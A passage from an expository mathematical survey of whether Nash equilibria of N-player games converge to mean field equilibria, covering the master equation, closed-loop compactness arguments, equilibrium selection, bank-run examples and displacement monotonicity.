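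Some models do not require solving the game with common noise. *Fast and slow mean-field games* (2026) considers states with a slow and a fast component, where the common noise enters only through the fast one. The fast component settles into its long-run average behaviour, which leaves an effective game without common noise. An equilibrium of this effective game gives approximate equilibria of the original game.

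### Limits that are not random

Fischer (2014), in *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games*, had used a similar compactness argument for games without common noise three months before Lacker's preprint appeared. He proved that if the empirical measures converge to a deterministic flow, then the limit is an ordinary MFE.

Fischer uses a weaker equilibrium condition than Lacker does. In a local ε-Nash equilibrium, as he calls it, a player cannot gain more than ε by switching to a strategy that uses only their own starting state and noise. The equilibrium strategies themselves may still use everyone's information. If the limiting flow is not random, information about other players doesn't help a player in the limit, so deviations that use it can be ignored.

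These deviations matter for random limits. In the game with the coin, suppose the coin is the sign of the sum of all players' Brownian motions at time 0.01, and from then on everyone moves in its direction at half speed. When N is large, a player who may use only their own noise knows almost nothing about the coin, so abandoning the common plan raises their cost from about −1 to about 0. The strategies therefore form a local equilibrium. But a player who sees everyone's noise can move in the same direction at full speed, finish at about ±1.99 on average, and lower their cost by about 0.99. The limit is random and isn't a weak MFE, because the crowd's movement reveals the coin right after time 0.01, and half speed is then not optimal.

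The assumption that the limit is not random is strong, and Fischer describes it as essentially part of the usual heuristic for mean field games. It holds if the players' strategies are independent and identically distributed, even if their common distribution changes with N. Exact Nash equilibria of this kind generally don't exist, but Fischer shows that local approximate Nash equilibria of this kind exist when the action set is compact, the coefficients are bounded and the starting states are independent draws from one distribution.

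### Costs that grow too fast

Lacker requires the cost of effort to grow faster than the other costs, which excludes costs that are quadratic in both the state and the action, such as those of the flocking game. If the two grow at the same rate (p = q), step 3 of the proof no longer bounds the players' effort, and there may be no equilibrium for the finite games to approach.

The game without an MFE from the discussion of Carmona and Delarue's assumptions shows what can happen. The drift is a, the running cost is a²/2, and the terminal cost is −X_i(1)X̄(1). Everyone starts at 1, and let there be no noise. If player i's final state is 1 + a_i, the best constant action satisfies

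a_i = X̄(1) + X_i(1)/N,

where the second term is the effect of the player's own weight in the average. If all players choose the same action a, this becomes a = (1 + a)(1 + 1/N), which gives a = −(N + 1). For N above 2, the player's cost is convex in the action, so this is an exact open-loop Nash equilibrium.

| Number of players | Equilibrium action | Final state of every player |
|---|---|---|
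| 10 | −11 | −10 |
| 100 | −101 | −100 |
| 1,000 | −1,001 | −1,000 |

Each finite game has an equilibrium, but the players move further away as N grows, so no subsequence of these equilibria converges. Under Lacker's growth assumption, the penalty for moving that fast would eventually outweigh any benefit.

Additional conditions can rule out this kind of escape, and Lacker expects his theorems to extend to quadratic games that satisfy them. Fischer's theorem already covers some linear-quadratic games. He assumes directly that the players' average effort, measured by E∫|a|^(2+δ) dt for some δ > 0, stays bounded as N grows. The equilibria in the table violate this assumption.

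Step 6 of Lacker's proof also relies on the other players' actions staying the same when one player deviates, and he leaves open whether closed-loop equilibria have the same limits.

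## Do exact equilibria converge when players observe each other's states?

In closed-loop play, the other players react when one player deviates, so the open-loop argument no longer applies.

### How reactions change an equilibrium

The exact equilibrium given earlier for the flocking game is the closed-loop one. The open-loop equilibrium has the same formula, except that the factor 1 − 1/N² in the denominator becomes 1 − 1/N. The table gives the rates at which players steer toward the current average at time 0 when λ = T = 1. Under the mean field rule, the rate is 0.5.

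| Number of players | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.286 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.452 |
| 100 | 0.4975 | 0.4950 |

Closed-loop players steer less strongly because they can rely on the others to move partway toward them. The effect is considerable with two players and very small with 100.

Reactions can be much stronger in other games. Suppose 10,000 players all move right whenever player 1 is above 0 and left otherwise. Player 1 then controls which way they all move, however large the population is. A convergence proof has to show either that such strategies cannot occur in equilibrium or that they do not prevent convergence.

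### The master equation

Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015) gave the first general proof of convergence in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*. In their game, player i's state follows dX_i = a_i dt + √2 dB_i. The player's running cost is L(X_i, a_i) + F(X_i, m_i) and the terminal cost is G(X_i, m_i), where m_i is the empirical measure of the other players. States are periodic, like positions on a circle. Let H(x, p) be the maximum of −a·p − L(x, a) over all actions a. If p is the gradient of a player's value function, the best action is −D_pH(x, p), where D_pH is the gradient of H in p.

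In a closed-loop equilibrium, the value functions v_1, …, v_N solve the Nash system

−∂_t v_i − Σ_j Δ_j v_i + H(x_i, D_i v_i) + Σ_(j≠i) D_pH(x_j, D_j v_j) · D_j v_i = F(x_i, m_i),

where D_j is the gradient and Δ_j the Laplacian (the sum of second derivatives) in player j's state. The last sum on the left describes how the other players' movements affect player i. It contains their value functions, which in turn depend on x_i.

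Because the players are interchangeable, v_i depends only on t, x_i and m_i, but the function that expresses this dependence changes with N. Lasry and Lions conjectured that it approaches a single function U(t, x, m), the value at time t of a player at x when the crowd has distribution m and everyone plays the MFE from then on. If we substitute U(t, x_i, m_i) for v_i in the Nash system and drop the terms that vanish as N grows, we get the master equation

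−∂_tU − Δ_xU + H(x, D_xU) − ∫ div_y D_mU m(dy) + ∫ D_mU · D_pH(y, D_xU(t, y, m)) m(dy) = F(x, m),

with U(T, x, m) = G(x, m). Here D_mU(t, x, m, y) is a derivative with respect to the distribution. It measures how U changes when the part of the crowd at y moves a little. The first three terms belong to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation of a single player, and the two integrals account for the crowd's movement through noise and through its own actions. Common noise adds further terms, including second derivatives in m.

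In the flocking game, whose states range over the whole line and whose noise has size σ, the solution is

U(t, x, m) = ½k(t)(x − m̄)² + (σ²/2) ln(1 + λ(T − t)), with k(t) = λ/(1 + λ(T − t)),

where m̄ is the average of m. The best action, −k(t)(x − m̄), steers toward the crowd's current average.

In general, one constructs U by solving the mean field equations from every starting time and distribution and recording the value at the start. Most of the paper is a proof that this U is smooth in m. The proof differentiates the mean field equations with respect to the starting distribution and uses the Lasry–Lions condition to prevent singularities from forming.

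### From the limit back to N players

Let u_i = U(t, x_i, m_i). These functions satisfy each equation of the Nash system with an error of at most C/N. Part of the error is a second-derivative term that the master equation omits. The rest arises because player j responds to m_j, which includes player i, whereas in the master equation all players respond to the same distribution.

This error includes the effect of the other players' reactions. If player i moves by one unit, each other player's action changes by order 1/N. Each of these changes affects player i's cost by order 1/N, so the N − 1 changes together have an effect of order 1/N. The estimate works because the derivatives of U are bounded by constants that don't depend on N. No such bounds were known for the v_i.

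A small error in each equation doesn't guarantee that u_i is close to v_i, because the errors in the N equations could add up. The proof therefore compares u_i and v_i along the paths the players' states take during the game.

1. Let the players start at independent positions and follow the exact equilibrium. Compare u_i and v_i along their paths. At the deadline, both equal the terminal cost.
2. Apply Itô's formula to (u_i − v_i)². The noise contributes the squared difference between the gradients of u_i and v_i, with a sign that helps the estimate.
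3. Bound the remaining terms. They contain the error C/N and the gaps between the other players' actions under u_j and under v_j, each multiplied by C/N. By symmetry, these gaps have the same average size as player i's own gap, so the term from step 2 can absorb them.
4. Apply Gronwall's inequality. The expected squared differences between the values and between the actions are at most of order 1/N².

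It follows that, from any starting positions, the average over players of |v_i − U(t, x_i, m_N)| is at most C/N. Each player's equilibrium path also stays, on average, within C/N of the path they would follow if everyone used the feedback from U with the current empirical measure.

In the flocking game with λ = T = σ = 1 and 100 players who all start at the same point, the closed-loop equilibrium cost is 0.3431, while U is 0.3466. With 10,000 players, the difference falls from 0.0035 to 0.000035.

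The distance between a player's path and that of an independent copy facing the limiting flow has a much weaker bound, of order N^(−1/(d+8)). With a constant of 1, this is 0.60 for 100 players in one dimension. The bound is weak almost entirely because it relies on an estimate of how far independent samples are from their law at all times at once. The bound on value functions also applies only on average over the players, and Cardaliaguet and colleagues did not know whether it holds for each player.

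### What a smooth solution costs

The Lasry–Lions condition is used only to construct U, not to compare u_i with v_i. It is unnecessary if the game is short enough, and the flocking game has a smooth U even though it violates the condition.

But *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* (Lacker and Le Flem, 2021) points out that a sufficiently smooth solution of the master equation can exist only if the MFE is unique. In the game with the coin, when two units of time are left and the crowd's average is 0, the final average may be 2, 0 or −2, depending on the MFE. A player at 1 then has an expected cost of −6, 0 or −2 respectively, so no single number can serve as U.

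*Convergence, Fluctuations and Large Deviations for finite state Mean Field Games* (2017) uses the method for games with finitely many states. Other work replaces the Lasry–Lions condition. For example, *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of control* (2025) obtains convergence rates under displacement monotonicity, which is closer to a convexity condition. According to *Distributed Equilibria for N-Player Differential Games with Interaction through Controls* (2026), the gaps between open-loop, closed-loop and distributed equilibria can now also be estimated directly, without the master equation.

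### Only a few players can be influential

In his paper on closed-loop equilibria, Lacker removed the uniqueness assumption by extending the compactness method to players who respond to everyone's current states or entire past paths. He assumes bounded, continuous drift and costs, and constant noise in every direction. He also requires a compact, convex set of actions and the convexity condition that turns relaxed controls into ordinary ones. If the strategies form an ε_N-Nash equilibrium with ε_N tending to zero, some subsequence of the empirical measures converges, and every limit is a weak MFE, as in the open-loop case.

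The hard step is to show that the limit is optimal. The proof requires that when player k switches to an alternative rule, the resulting crowd still resembles the original one. This may not hold for a particular k, as when all the players watch player 1 and player 1 switches. Lacker shows that it holds on average over k.

1. As in Carmona and Lacker's proof, keep the paths fixed and let player k's switch change only their probabilities, by a weight ζ_k with average 1. The others' rules are functions of the paths and stay the same, so the weight already allows for their reactions.
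2. A single ζ_k can be far from 1. But the weights of different players come from independent noises and are therefore uncorrelated, so their average has variance at most (e^(c²T) − 1)/N. Here c is the largest possible change in a player's drift, divided by the size of the noise.
3. Now pick the deviating player at random. For any event that involves the crowd, the deviation changes the probability by at most

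½ √((e^(c²T) − 1)/N).

With c = T = 1 and 10,000 players, this is 0.0066, or less than one percentage point. It is this small because the crowd's behaviour cannot depend strongly on thousands of independent noises at once. Player 1 may control the crowd, but the chance of picking player 1 is one in 10,000.

The rest of the proof uses only an average over players, so the theorem still holds if only the average deviation gain tends to zero. If the Lasry–Lions condition and the usual convexity assumptions make the MFE unique, the whole sequence converges to it, without requiring a smooth master equation. As in the open-loop case, the method gives no convergence rate, and the assumption of bounded drift excludes the flocking game.

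Combined with the open-loop results, the theorem implies that for any sequence of closed-loop approximate equilibria there is a sequence of open-loop ones with the same limit. Lacker mentions a game in which this fails because the interactions between players are too singular.

### Can reacting players reach every weak equilibrium?

Closed-loop players can approach any MFE with a nonrandom flow, as Lacker showed under somewhat stronger conditions. Weak MFEs with a random flow are harder to reach. Their feedback rules depend on the history of the flow, and if all N players apply such a rule to the actual crowd, the limiting equation has more than one solution. In general, one cannot tell which solution the finite crowd will approach, or with what probabilities. Lacker found examples where the limit is a random mixture of ordinary MFEs, but left open whether closed-loop players can approach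 a weak MFE that is not such a mixture.

In the game with the coin, players who remember past positions can watch player 1's position between times 1 and 1.01, instead of player 1's noise, and move right if it has risen. Player 1 can then influence the result by pushing, but a push at full speed moves player 1 by only 0.01, while the noise typically moves player 1 by 0.1. The push raises the chance of the preferred outcome from 50% to 54%, which saves player 1 at most about 0.11. If the interval lasts 0.0001, the chance rises to only 50.4%.

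Lacker and Le Flem recover all weak MFEs by giving the players a common signal, a random process that everyone sees and that is independent of the players' own noises and starting states. The coin could be such a signal. They also extend the convergence theorem to common noise, to drifts and costs that may grow with the state, and to starting states that may be dependent. As in the translation-invariant games of the previous section, they remove the common noise by shifting every state by the common shock. They still assume that the actions lie in a compact set, and they call this the "most unfortunate" of their assumptions.

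Around the same time, Mao Fabrice Djete proved a similar convergence theorem. He also showed that closed-loop players with memory can reach every weak MFE without an added signal, so open-loop and closed-loop approximate equilibria have the same limits. According to Lacker and Le Flem, his proof requires common noise that doesn't vanish, bounded costs and a Lipschitz drift. Whether players without memory can reach every weak MFE remained open, even in games without common noise.

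### Punishment in games that never end

All of these theorems concern games that end at a fixed time. *An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2019) studies players who minimise their long-run average cost. States are again periodic, with dX_i = a_i dt + dB_i, and the running cost is L(a_i, X_i) + F(m_i). Since F depends only on the other players, nobody in the mean field game can influence it, and the MFE is unique. In the finite game, players remember everyone's past positions but can't see actions.

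For example, suppose players move on a circle. Effort a costs ½a² per unit of time, and F is minus the average cosine of the other players' angles, so everyone benefits when the others gather near angle 0. In the MFE nobody makes an effort, the crowd spreads out evenly, and the average cost is 0. A planner would make everyone steer toward angle 0. Under the best such rule, the effort costs 0.21 and the average cosine rises to 0.74, for a total cost of about −0.54. A player who stops steering lowers their own cost by 0.21, unless the others respond.

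Cardaliaguet and Rainer's strategies make them respond.

1. Everyone follows the planner's rule and keeps a record of how much time each player has spent in each part of the circle.
2. If, after a long initial period, any player's record differs too much from the expected one, everyone switches permanently to a rule that harms them all. In the example, they steer toward the opposite side of the circle, where F is 0.74.
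3. False alarms are rare, because the record of a player who follows the rule converges to the expected one. A longer initial period makes them as rare as desired.
4. A deviator who escapes detection must divide their time in almost the expected proportions, and the planner's rule is the cheapest way to do that. A deviator who is caught pays at least 0.74 per unit of time from then on. Whatever they saved earlier makes no difference to a long-run average.

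These strategies are therefore an approximate equilibrium with a cost of about −0.54. The same construction works for other costs, because the threat can also support behaviour that is worse than the MFE. Every cost from the planner's minimum up to an upper bound is a limit of the costs of symmetric approximate equilibria with arbitrarily small deviation gains. The upper bound, which is excluded, is the lowest individual cost from L plus the highest value of F. In the example, the range runs from about −0.54 to 1, although the only MFE has cost 0.

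Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. They usually assume that players see each other's actions and so notice a deviation at once. If players could see actions, the threat would also work in games with a deadline, and Lacker's theorem would be false. When players see only positions, noise hides a deviation for a while. After one unit of time in the example, it is hard to tell a player who follows the rule from one who makes no effort. After 100 units, the first player's average cosine is typically within 0.04 of 0.74, and the second's is typically within 0.14 of 0.

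Lacker's averaging argument makes this precise, because punishment is an event that involves the crowd. With c = T = 1 and 10,000 players, a randomly chosen deviator raises the probability of punishment by at most 0.7 percentage points. If the crowd rarely punishes anyone when all players follow the rule, it will rarely punish a typical deviator either. A stricter test would not help, because it would flag some of the many players who followed the rule.

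The bound weakens as the game gets longer. With c = 1, it excludes nothing once T exceeds about 11 for 10,000 players, or about 15 for a million. For any fixed deadline, the bound is small when the population is large enough. Without a deadline, the players can first count themselves and then wait as long as they need before judging anyone.

The construction depends on memory. When Cardaliaguet and Rainer wrote, it was still open whether the long-run equilibria given by the Nash system, in which players respond only to current positions, converge to the MFE.

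## Which mean field equilibria are limits of exact Nash equilibria?

As in the game of picking 0 or 1, an MFE can give strategies that have a small deviation gain but are far from every exact Nash equilibrium. Limits of exact equilibria are weak MFEs, but if a game has several MFEs, the exact equilibria may approach only some of them.

Researchers have studied in detail which MFEs are limits of exact equilibria in three such games. In all three, players benefit from doing what the others do, the opposite of the Lasry–Lions condition.

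### A crowd that follows its majority

Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018), in *On the Convergence Problem in Mean Field Games*, study a game with two states, 1 and −1, which could stand for two rival technologies. Each player chooses a rate a of switching states, at a running cost of a²/2. At the final time T, a player in state x has a terminal cost of −x·m, where m is the average state of the other players, so the terminal cost is lower for players in the majority state.

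Suppose players expect the crowd's final average to be a positive number M. Those in state 1 then stay there, and those in state −1 switch at rate

2M/(1 + M(T − t)).

If everyone does this, the share of players in state −1 shrinks by a factor of (1 + MT)² over the game. The expectation is therefore correct only if 1 − M = (1 − m_0)/(1 + MT)², where m_0 is the initial average. The case of negative M is symmetric.

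For T = 2, both cases reduce to 4M³ − 3M = m_0. If 60% of the players start in state 1, then m_0 = 0.2 and there are three solutions.

| Final average M | Final share in state 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95% |
| −0.07 | 47% |
| −0.83 | 8% |

In the third MFE, most of the original majority makes the effort to switch, because each player expects the others to switch. If the game lasted less than about 1.02 units of time, only the first MFE would exist.

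The finite game, in which players see everyone's state, has exactly one Nash equilibrium in feedback strategies. Cecchin and colleagues prove that in this equilibrium nobody in the majority ever switches. Working backward from the deadline, they track the advantage of being in the majority and how much a player in the majority gains when one more player joins it. Both are positive at the deadline. Going back in time, each can shrink at most exponentially as long as both are positive, so neither reaches zero.

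The majority can therefore only grow, which rules out the second and third MFEs. If 60% of a large population starts in state 1, about 95% finish there. Each player's value function is within order 1/N of its limit, and each player's path is within order 1/√N of the path of an independent copy that follows the first MFE. With 100 players who each start in state 1 with probability 0.6, there is a 2% chance that the majority starts in state −1, in which case that majority grows instead.

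The constants in these bounds grow without limit as the starting split approaches 50–50. Simulations suggest that from an exactly even split the crowd goes either way with probability 1/2, but Cecchin and colleagues do not prove this.

Their result also shows that a particular discontinuous solution of the master equation can replace a smooth one. In this game the equation reduces to a conservation law in one variable, the kind of equation that describes shock waves in traffic. When T exceeds 1/2, its solutions develop a jump at the even split, and several generalised solutions exist. The finite games converge to the entropy solution, which specialists in these equations regard as the physically meaningful one. The comparison argument of Cardaliaguet and colleagues still works on either side of the jump because the crowd never crosses it.

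The MFEs that the finite game rules out still give approximate equilibria. Suppose the starting states are independent and all players follow the third MFE. A deviator who sees only their own state gains nothing, for any N, because the others' final average is independent of the deviator's state and has expected value M. A deviator who sees everyone can gain at most 2T(1 − M²)/(N − 1), by the same reasoning as in the flocking game. This is about 0.013 for 100 players, compared with an average cost of −0.46.

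### Three ways to choose

*Selection of Equilibria in a Linear Quadratic Mean-Field Game* (Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom, 2018) studies a game in which players start at 0 and move on a line. In a simple case, the drift of a player's position X is the action a, the running cost is ½(a² + X²), and the terminal cost is ½(X(1) − h(z))², where z is the average final position of the other players. The target h(z) rises linearly from −1 to 1 as z goes from −0.316 to 0.316, and is constant outside this range.

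There are three MFEs, with final averages −0.43, 0 and 0.43. If everyone aims at 1, the running costs limit the final average to 0.43. That is still above 0.316, so 1 is the right target.

Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom compare three methods of selecting among these MFEs.

- **Vanishing common noise.** Add a common noise to every player's state. However small it is, the game then has a unique MFE. As the noise tends to zero, this MFE approaches a lottery that picks −0.43 or 0.43, each with probability 1/2.
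- **Finite N.** As N grows, the average in the N-player equilibrium approaches the same lottery.
- **Least cost.** With noise of size 1, a player's expected cost is 0.50 in the MFE with average 0, and 0.78 in the other two. This method picks 0.

The first two methods agree because the average of N private noises acts on the crowd like a common noise of size σ/√N, or 0.1 for 100 players with σ = 1. During the first half of the game, if the average is slightly above 0, players do best by aiming at 1, which pushes the average further up, so a tiny random movement is enough to decide the direction. If everybody instead starts slightly above 0, both methods should pick only the MFE whose average stays positive.

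The least-cost method has a more basic weakness. Subtracting 2z² from every player's cost changes nobody's behaviour, since players cannot influence z, the average of the others. But it lowers the cost of the MFEs with averages ±0.43 to 0.41, below the 0.50 of the MFE with average 0, so the method now selects them instead.

Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom derive the finite-N result from the first-order conditions for an open-loop equilibrium, which have a unique solution. They don't discuss whether these conditions are sufficient. The conditions are sufficient because a player's cost is convex in their own control when the average includes only the other players.

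### Depositors who watch each other

Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2018) study a bank run in *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*. Each depositor estimates the bank's default risk as a private signal plus c times the share of other depositors who have already withdrawn. Depositors withdraw once this estimate reaches the interest rate r.

Let r = c = 1, and let the signals be constant in time and independent, with a tent-shaped density that peaks at 1/2 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. In an MFE, the share u who withdraw must equal the share with signals of at least 1 − u, so u is 0, 1/2 or 1.

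The equilibrium at 1/2 is fragile. Suppose 5,050 of 10,000 depositors have signals above 1/2 and withdraw. The share of withdrawals is then 0.505, so about 100 depositors with signals just below 1/2 also withdraw. About 200 more follow them, and the process continues until everyone has withdrawn. If only 4,950 signals are above 1/2, the same process runs in reverse until nobody withdraws.

In this example, one withdrawal near u = 1/2 triggers two others on average. In general, let α be the average number of other withdrawals that one withdrawal triggers. Nutz and colleagues prove that an MFE is a limit of exact equilibria if α is below 1 at all times, and is not if α is above 1 throughout some time interval.

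They also calculate the expected number of exact equilibria near an MFE, which approaches

e^(−α)/|1 − α|

as the population grows. Let k be a possible number of withdrawals, and compare it with the number of depositors who would want to withdraw if k others had done so. The difference between these two numbers behaves like a random walk that drifts by α − 1 each time k rises by one, so it equals zero about 1/|1 − α| times on average. Each such k gives an equilibrium only if no depositor's decision would change with one withdrawal fewer, which has probability e^(−α).

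For α = 2 the formula gives 0.135. In simulations with 10,000 depositors, about 12.5% of the sampled populations had an exact equilibrium near 1/2. So most populations have no exact equilibrium there, although withdrawing exactly when one's signal is above 1/2 is close to optimal for each depositor if the others do the same.

In borderline cases, an MFE may or may not be a limit of exact equilibria. Suppose each depositor's signal is 2 or 1/2 with equal probability. Those with signal 2 always withdraw, and the others withdraw once half of the population has. Half withdrawing and everyone withdrawing are both MFEs. In the finite-population equilibrium with the fewest withdrawals, everyone withdraws if at least half of the signals are 2, and otherwise only those with signal 2 withdraw. As the population grows, this equilibrium converges to a random limit, which is each of the two MFEs with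 probability 1/2. No sequence of exact equilibria converges to the MFE where half withdraw. Nutz and colleagues show that a suitable, arbitrarily small shift of all signals removes such borderline cases at almost all times.

### The planner's cost

The first two games are potential games, which means that a single function of the crowd's distribution, the potential, determines how each player's cost depends on the crowd. When a small part of the crowd moves from one state to another, the potential changes in proportion to the difference in an individual's cost between the two states. Suppose a planner controls everyone and minimises the average cost of effort plus the potential. The planner's first-order conditions are the MFE equations, so every optimal plan is an MFE, but some MFEs are not optimal.

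This planner does not minimise the players' average cost. In the two-state game, the players' average terminal cost is −M², while the potential is −M²/2.

| Game | MFE (final average) | Player's average cost | Planner's cost | Limit of exact equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 0.90 | −0.64 | −0.24 | yes |
| Two states | −0.07 | 0.004 | 0.006 | no |
| Two states | −0.83 | −0.46 | −0.11 | no |
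| Linear-quadratic | 0.43 or −0.43 | 0.78 | −0.06 | each with probability 1/2 |
| Linear-quadratic | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | no |

In both games, exact equilibria approach the MFEs with the lowest planner's cost. Cecchin and Dianetti (2026) conjecture that this holds for potential mean field games in general, and prove it for open-loop equilibria of a class of linear-quadratic games in any dimension, where each player's target depends on the crowd's average through the gradient of a potential.

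1. Write down the first-order conditions of all N players. For large N they have exactly one solution, which is the unique Nash equilibrium.
2. Average these conditions over the players. Because the dynamics are linear, the result involves only the average state and the average control.
3. These averaged equations are the first-order conditions of a planner who steers a single path with noise of size σ/√N. The planner's cost is the one above plus corrections of order 1/N. The equations have only one solution, so the crowd's average in the Nash equilibrium is this planner's optimal path.
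4. Let N grow. The noise and the corrections vanish, and a compactness argument shows that every limit is an optimal path for the planner without noise.

For almost every starting average, there is only one optimal path, and the whole sequence then converges to it. The same theorem holds for vanishing common noise.

When several paths are optimal, the theorem doesn't give their probabilities, but symmetry sometimes does. For example, suppose players start at the origin of a plane and have one unit of time. Their running cost is ½|a|² for effort a, and they want to finish near the point that lies in the direction of the crowd's average, at distance tanh(4s) from the origin, where s is the average's distance from the origin. In one MFE the average stays at the origin, and for every direction there is another in which it finishes 0.48 from the origin. In the limit of large N, the average in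 the exact equilibrium moves in a uniformly random direction.

The conjecture remains open for most potential games, including those where costs depend more generally on the whole distribution. A proof cannot treat the finite game as a potential game too, because in general it isn't one. Cecchin and Dianetti also point out that the cooperative and non-cooperative finite games are generally not close.

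The criterion fails without noise. Everyone staying at 0 is then an exact equilibrium of the linear-quadratic game for every N, although it does not minimize the planner's cost. The criterion also fails in games played once. Suppose players choose A or B, and each player's cost is the share of other players who chose differently, plus 0.1 if the player chose B. The planner prefers everyone to choose A, but everyone choosing B is also an exact equilibrium for every N.

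### Is exact equilibrium the right test?

Nutz and colleagues argue that MFEs that are not limits of exact equilibria are questionable when interpreted as equilibria of games with many players. This is a good reason to be cautious when using an MFE as a prediction. But players of a large game may not be able to find an exact equilibrium.

The test also depends on what players can see. In the two-state game with independent starting states, all three MFEs are exact Nash equilibria for every N if players can see only their own state. Two of them fail to be limits of Nash equilibria only when players can see the current majority and respond to it.

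In the linear-quadratic game, each player's cost is 0.28 lower in the MFE with average 0 than in the other two MFEs. With 100 players and σ = 1, a player who deviates from it would save less than 0.01, even knowing the others' final average in advance. Players who ignore such small savings could stay near 0 and all be better off than in the exact equilibrium.

But if all players start to respond to small movements of the average, they push it away from 0, just as the depositors' small responses build up into a run or a return of confidence.

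One can therefore ask whether a small error in players' expectations grows or shrinks as they adjust to each other. Suppose players in the two-state game expect a final average of −0.80. Their best replies produce −0.82, which is closer to the equilibrium value of −0.83. If they expect −0.10 instead, their best replies produce −0.17, which is further from the equilibrium value of −0.07. The second MFE is therefore unstable and the third is stable, but exact equilibria never approach the third.

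The three tests thus select different MFEs. All three MFEs give approximate equilibria, two are stable when players adjust their expectations, and one is the limit of exact equilibria. If players commit to a plan and cannot observe the others, the third MFE is a reasonable prediction whenever they have reason to expect it, such as a public announcement. If they can see the current majority and reconsider at every moment, the exact equilibrium is the better prediction.

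## Does the result hold when players respond to actions, control their noise or differ from one another?

Most of the theorems so far assume that players respond to one another's states, have noise of a fixed size and are interchangeable. These assumptions often fail in practice. Firms respond to each other's current output, investors choose how much risk to take, and a central bank has more influence than any household.

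### Responding to actions

Suppose many firms extract ore. A firm that extracts at rate a pays ½a² per unit of time and sells at the price P − cā, where ā is the average rate of all firms. Its state is the amount it has extracted so far, so the drift is a. Let y be the adjoint variable, the rate at which the firm's remaining cost rises with its state, perhaps because deeper ore is harder to reach. The best rate minimises ay + ½a² − a(P − cā), which gives

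a = P − y − cā.

In Carmona and Delarue's proof, the best action was a known function of the time, the state, the adjoint variable and the distribution of states. Here it also depends on what every other firm does at the same moment. The MFE therefore contains a second fixed point, in which the actions at each time must be best replies to the distribution of actions they produce. Averaging the equation gives ā = (P − ȳ)/(1 + c), where ȳ is the average of y. If c = −0.9, so that the price rises with output, a change in ȳ moves ā ten times as far. At c = −1 there is no solution unless ȳ = P.

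When players respond to one another's actions, a mean field equilibrium still gives near-equilibrium strategies if the costs, drift and feedback rule are Lipschitz. Once everyone's rule is fixed, each player's action is a function of their state, so the coupling argument bounds the error in both. It is harder to prove that exact equilibria of the finite games converge to a mean field equilibrium. In the finite game, the N players respond to one another's actions through N equations that differ slightly from the mean field equation, so a proof has to show that the solutions of these equations approach those of the mean field equation as N grows.

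Laurière and Tangpi (2022), in *Convergence of Large Population Games to Mean Field Games*, proved the first convergence rates for such games. They avoid the second fixed point by assuming separability, which means that the drift and the running cost may depend on the distribution of actions only through terms that don't contain the player's own action. A trader whose shares lose value when others sell fits this assumption, because the loss depends on how many shares the trader holds, not on how fast the trader sells. The ore game doesn't fit, because revenue is the firm's own output times a price that depends on everyone's output.

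They then write the open-loop equilibrium as a system in which each player's state runs forward in time and the adjoint variable runs backward from the deadline. They treat each player's state and adjoint variable as one particle and prove propagation of chaos for the N particles. Gronwall's inequality alone is no longer enough, because a gap in the adjoint variable depends on later gaps in the state, which depend on earlier gaps in the adjoint variable. Let R be the largest typical gap between a player's state and that of an independent copy, Q the corresponding gap for the adjoint variable, and S the sampling error.

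1. Working backward from the deadline gives Q ≤ C(R + S).
2. Working forward from the start gives R ≤ CT(R + Q + S).
3. Substituting the first bound into the second gives R ≤ C′T(R + S). If C′T is less than 1, then R is at most a constant times S.

The argument therefore needs a short game. In a long game, errors in players' expectations may not shrink. In the earlier example of a game without an MFE, if players' expectation of the final average is wrong by e, the average they produce is wrong by Te, so at T = 1 the error no longer shrinks. For longer games, Laurière and Tangpi assume instead that the drift pulls any two states together at a rate above a threshold. But this threshold grows exponentially with T, and it also rises with a Lipschitz constant that a stronger pull tends to increase.

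### Displacement monotonicity

*Quantitative Convergence for Displacement Monotone Mean Field Games of Controls* (Jackson and Mészáros, 2025) assumes neither separability nor a short time horizon. In its model the drift is the action, the running cost is L(x, a, μ) and the terminal cost is G(x, m), where μ is the joint distribution of the other players' states and actions and m is the distribution of their states. The model can include common noise.

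Take any two crowds and pair each member (X, a) of one with a member (X′, a′) of the other, in any way. Write Δ for the difference between the two members of a pair, and L_x, L_a and G_x for the marginal costs, the derivatives of L and G in the player's own state or action. Jackson and Mészáros assume that

E[ΔL_a · Δa + ΔL_x · ΔX] ≥ C_1 E|Δa|² − C_2 E|ΔX|²,

E[ΔG_x · ΔX] ≥ −C_3 E|ΔX|²,

with C_1 > TC_3 + ½T²C_2. Displacement monotonicity in the usual sense has C_2 = C_3 = 0. Roughly, when a crowd moves, its members' marginal costs must on average rise in the direction in which they moved.

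The flocking game satisfies displacement monotonicity, although it violates the Lasry–Lions condition. Its marginal terminal cost is λ(x − m̄), so the second expectation is λ times the variance of ΔX, which is never negative. The terminal cost ∫exp(−(x − y)²/2) m(dy), which penalises players for standing close to others, satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition but not displacement monotonicity, because the second inequality holds only with C_3 ≥ 1. If the cost of effort is ½a², then C_1 = 1, and the assumption covers games that last less than one unit of time.

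The condition makes the second fixed point unique. Suppose two sets of actions solve it for the same states and adjoint variables. A player's best action satisfies L_a = −y, so ΔL_a = 0. Since ΔX = 0 as well, the first inequality becomes 0 ≥ C_1 E|Δa|², so the two sets coincide. In the ore game, C_1 = 1 + c when c lies between −1 and 0, so the condition fails at c = −1, exactly where the fixed point fails.

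It also closes the loop that limited Laurière and Tangpi to short games.

1. Couple each player of the finite game with a copy that follows the MFE. Let Δ now stand for the gap between player and copy, and average over players as well as over the noise. Since the drift is the action, ΔX is the accumulated gap in actions.
2. Follow E[ΔX · ΔY], where Y is the adjoint variable. It starts at zero. Apart from sampling errors, its rate of change is −E[Δa · ΔL_a + ΔX · ΔL_x], which is at most −C_1 E|Δa|² + C_2 E|ΔX|².
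3. At the deadline Y = G_x, so E[ΔX · ΔY] is at least −C_3 E|ΔX(T)|².
4. Since ΔX is the accumulated gap in actions, E|ΔX(T)|² is at most T ∫E|Δa|² dt, and ∫E|ΔX|² dt is at most ½T² times the same integral. Together these give

(C_1 − TC_3 − ½T²C_2) ∫E|Δa|² dt ≤ sampling errors.

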